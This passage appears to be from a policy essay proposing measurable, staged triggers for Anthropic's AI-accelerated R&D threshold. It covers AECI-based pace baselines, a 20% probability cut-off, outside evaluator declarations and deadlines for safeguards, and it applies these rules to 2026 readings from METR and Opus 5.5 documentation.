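### A better-specified threshold

Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. A version along these lines would remove most of the arguments of November 2026:

1. Anthropic measures its pace by the growth of the best AECI score among all the models it has trained, including unreleased ones, using a fixed set of tests. It publishes the baseline now, as a number of points per month, and names the models behind it.
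2. The first stage begins at 1.5 times the baseline, whatever the cause. The second begins at 2 times, if AI plausibly contributed a substantial part.
3. A stage begins when there is at least a 20% chance that the true pace has passed its cut-off.
4. Anthropic takes a reading whenever it finishes training a major model, and at least every two months. It also forecasts the score of the next model and counts the research tasks that AI completes without human help, using its logs and not polls. A forecast above a cut-off starts the stage early.
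5. An outside evaluator with access like METR's can declare a crossing. Anthropic may dispute the finding, but it starts the response in the meantime.
6. Each stage has a list of safeguards and a date for each one. If a safeguard is late, Anthropic may not use a more capable model for its own research until the safeguard is ready.
7. Anthropic publishes the estimate, the interval and the decision within 30 days, even if it keeps the evidence secret.

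The first stage does not depend on why progress sped up, because a faster pace leaves less time for every other safeguard whether the cause is AI, better management or a new data center. The cause matters more for predicting whether progress will keep speeding up, so it belongs in the second stage. Setting the trigger at a 20% chance of a crossing implies that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Anthropic could choose a different ratio, but it would have to state it.

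These rules would have led to earlier action in 2026. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before thezvi wrote about METR's study, so the first stage would have begun no later than the release of that documentation. METR's figures give a 40% chance that the speed-up had passed 2, which would have been enough to begin the second stage in November without debating whether 1.9 was close enough. If the baseline had to be 20% higher, that chance would fall to roughly 15%, just short of the cut-off. Whether the second stage began would therefore depend on the published baseline, which Anthropic would have had to choose before it knew the result.

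It is easy to choose good numbers after seeing the data, and these would also produce false alarms. With errors like METR's, a company whose pace had risen to only 1.3 times the baseline could easily get a reading that started the first stage. That would be acceptable if the first stage consisted of better logging, earlier security work and more frequent readings. The last rule on safeguards, which restricts a company's use of its own best models, would be a much greater burden, and Anthropic would probably object that its competitors face no such rule. It could partly answer that objection by applying the restriction only if its competitors accept the same one. The measurements, the outside declaration and the publication of the result don't require competitors to agree.
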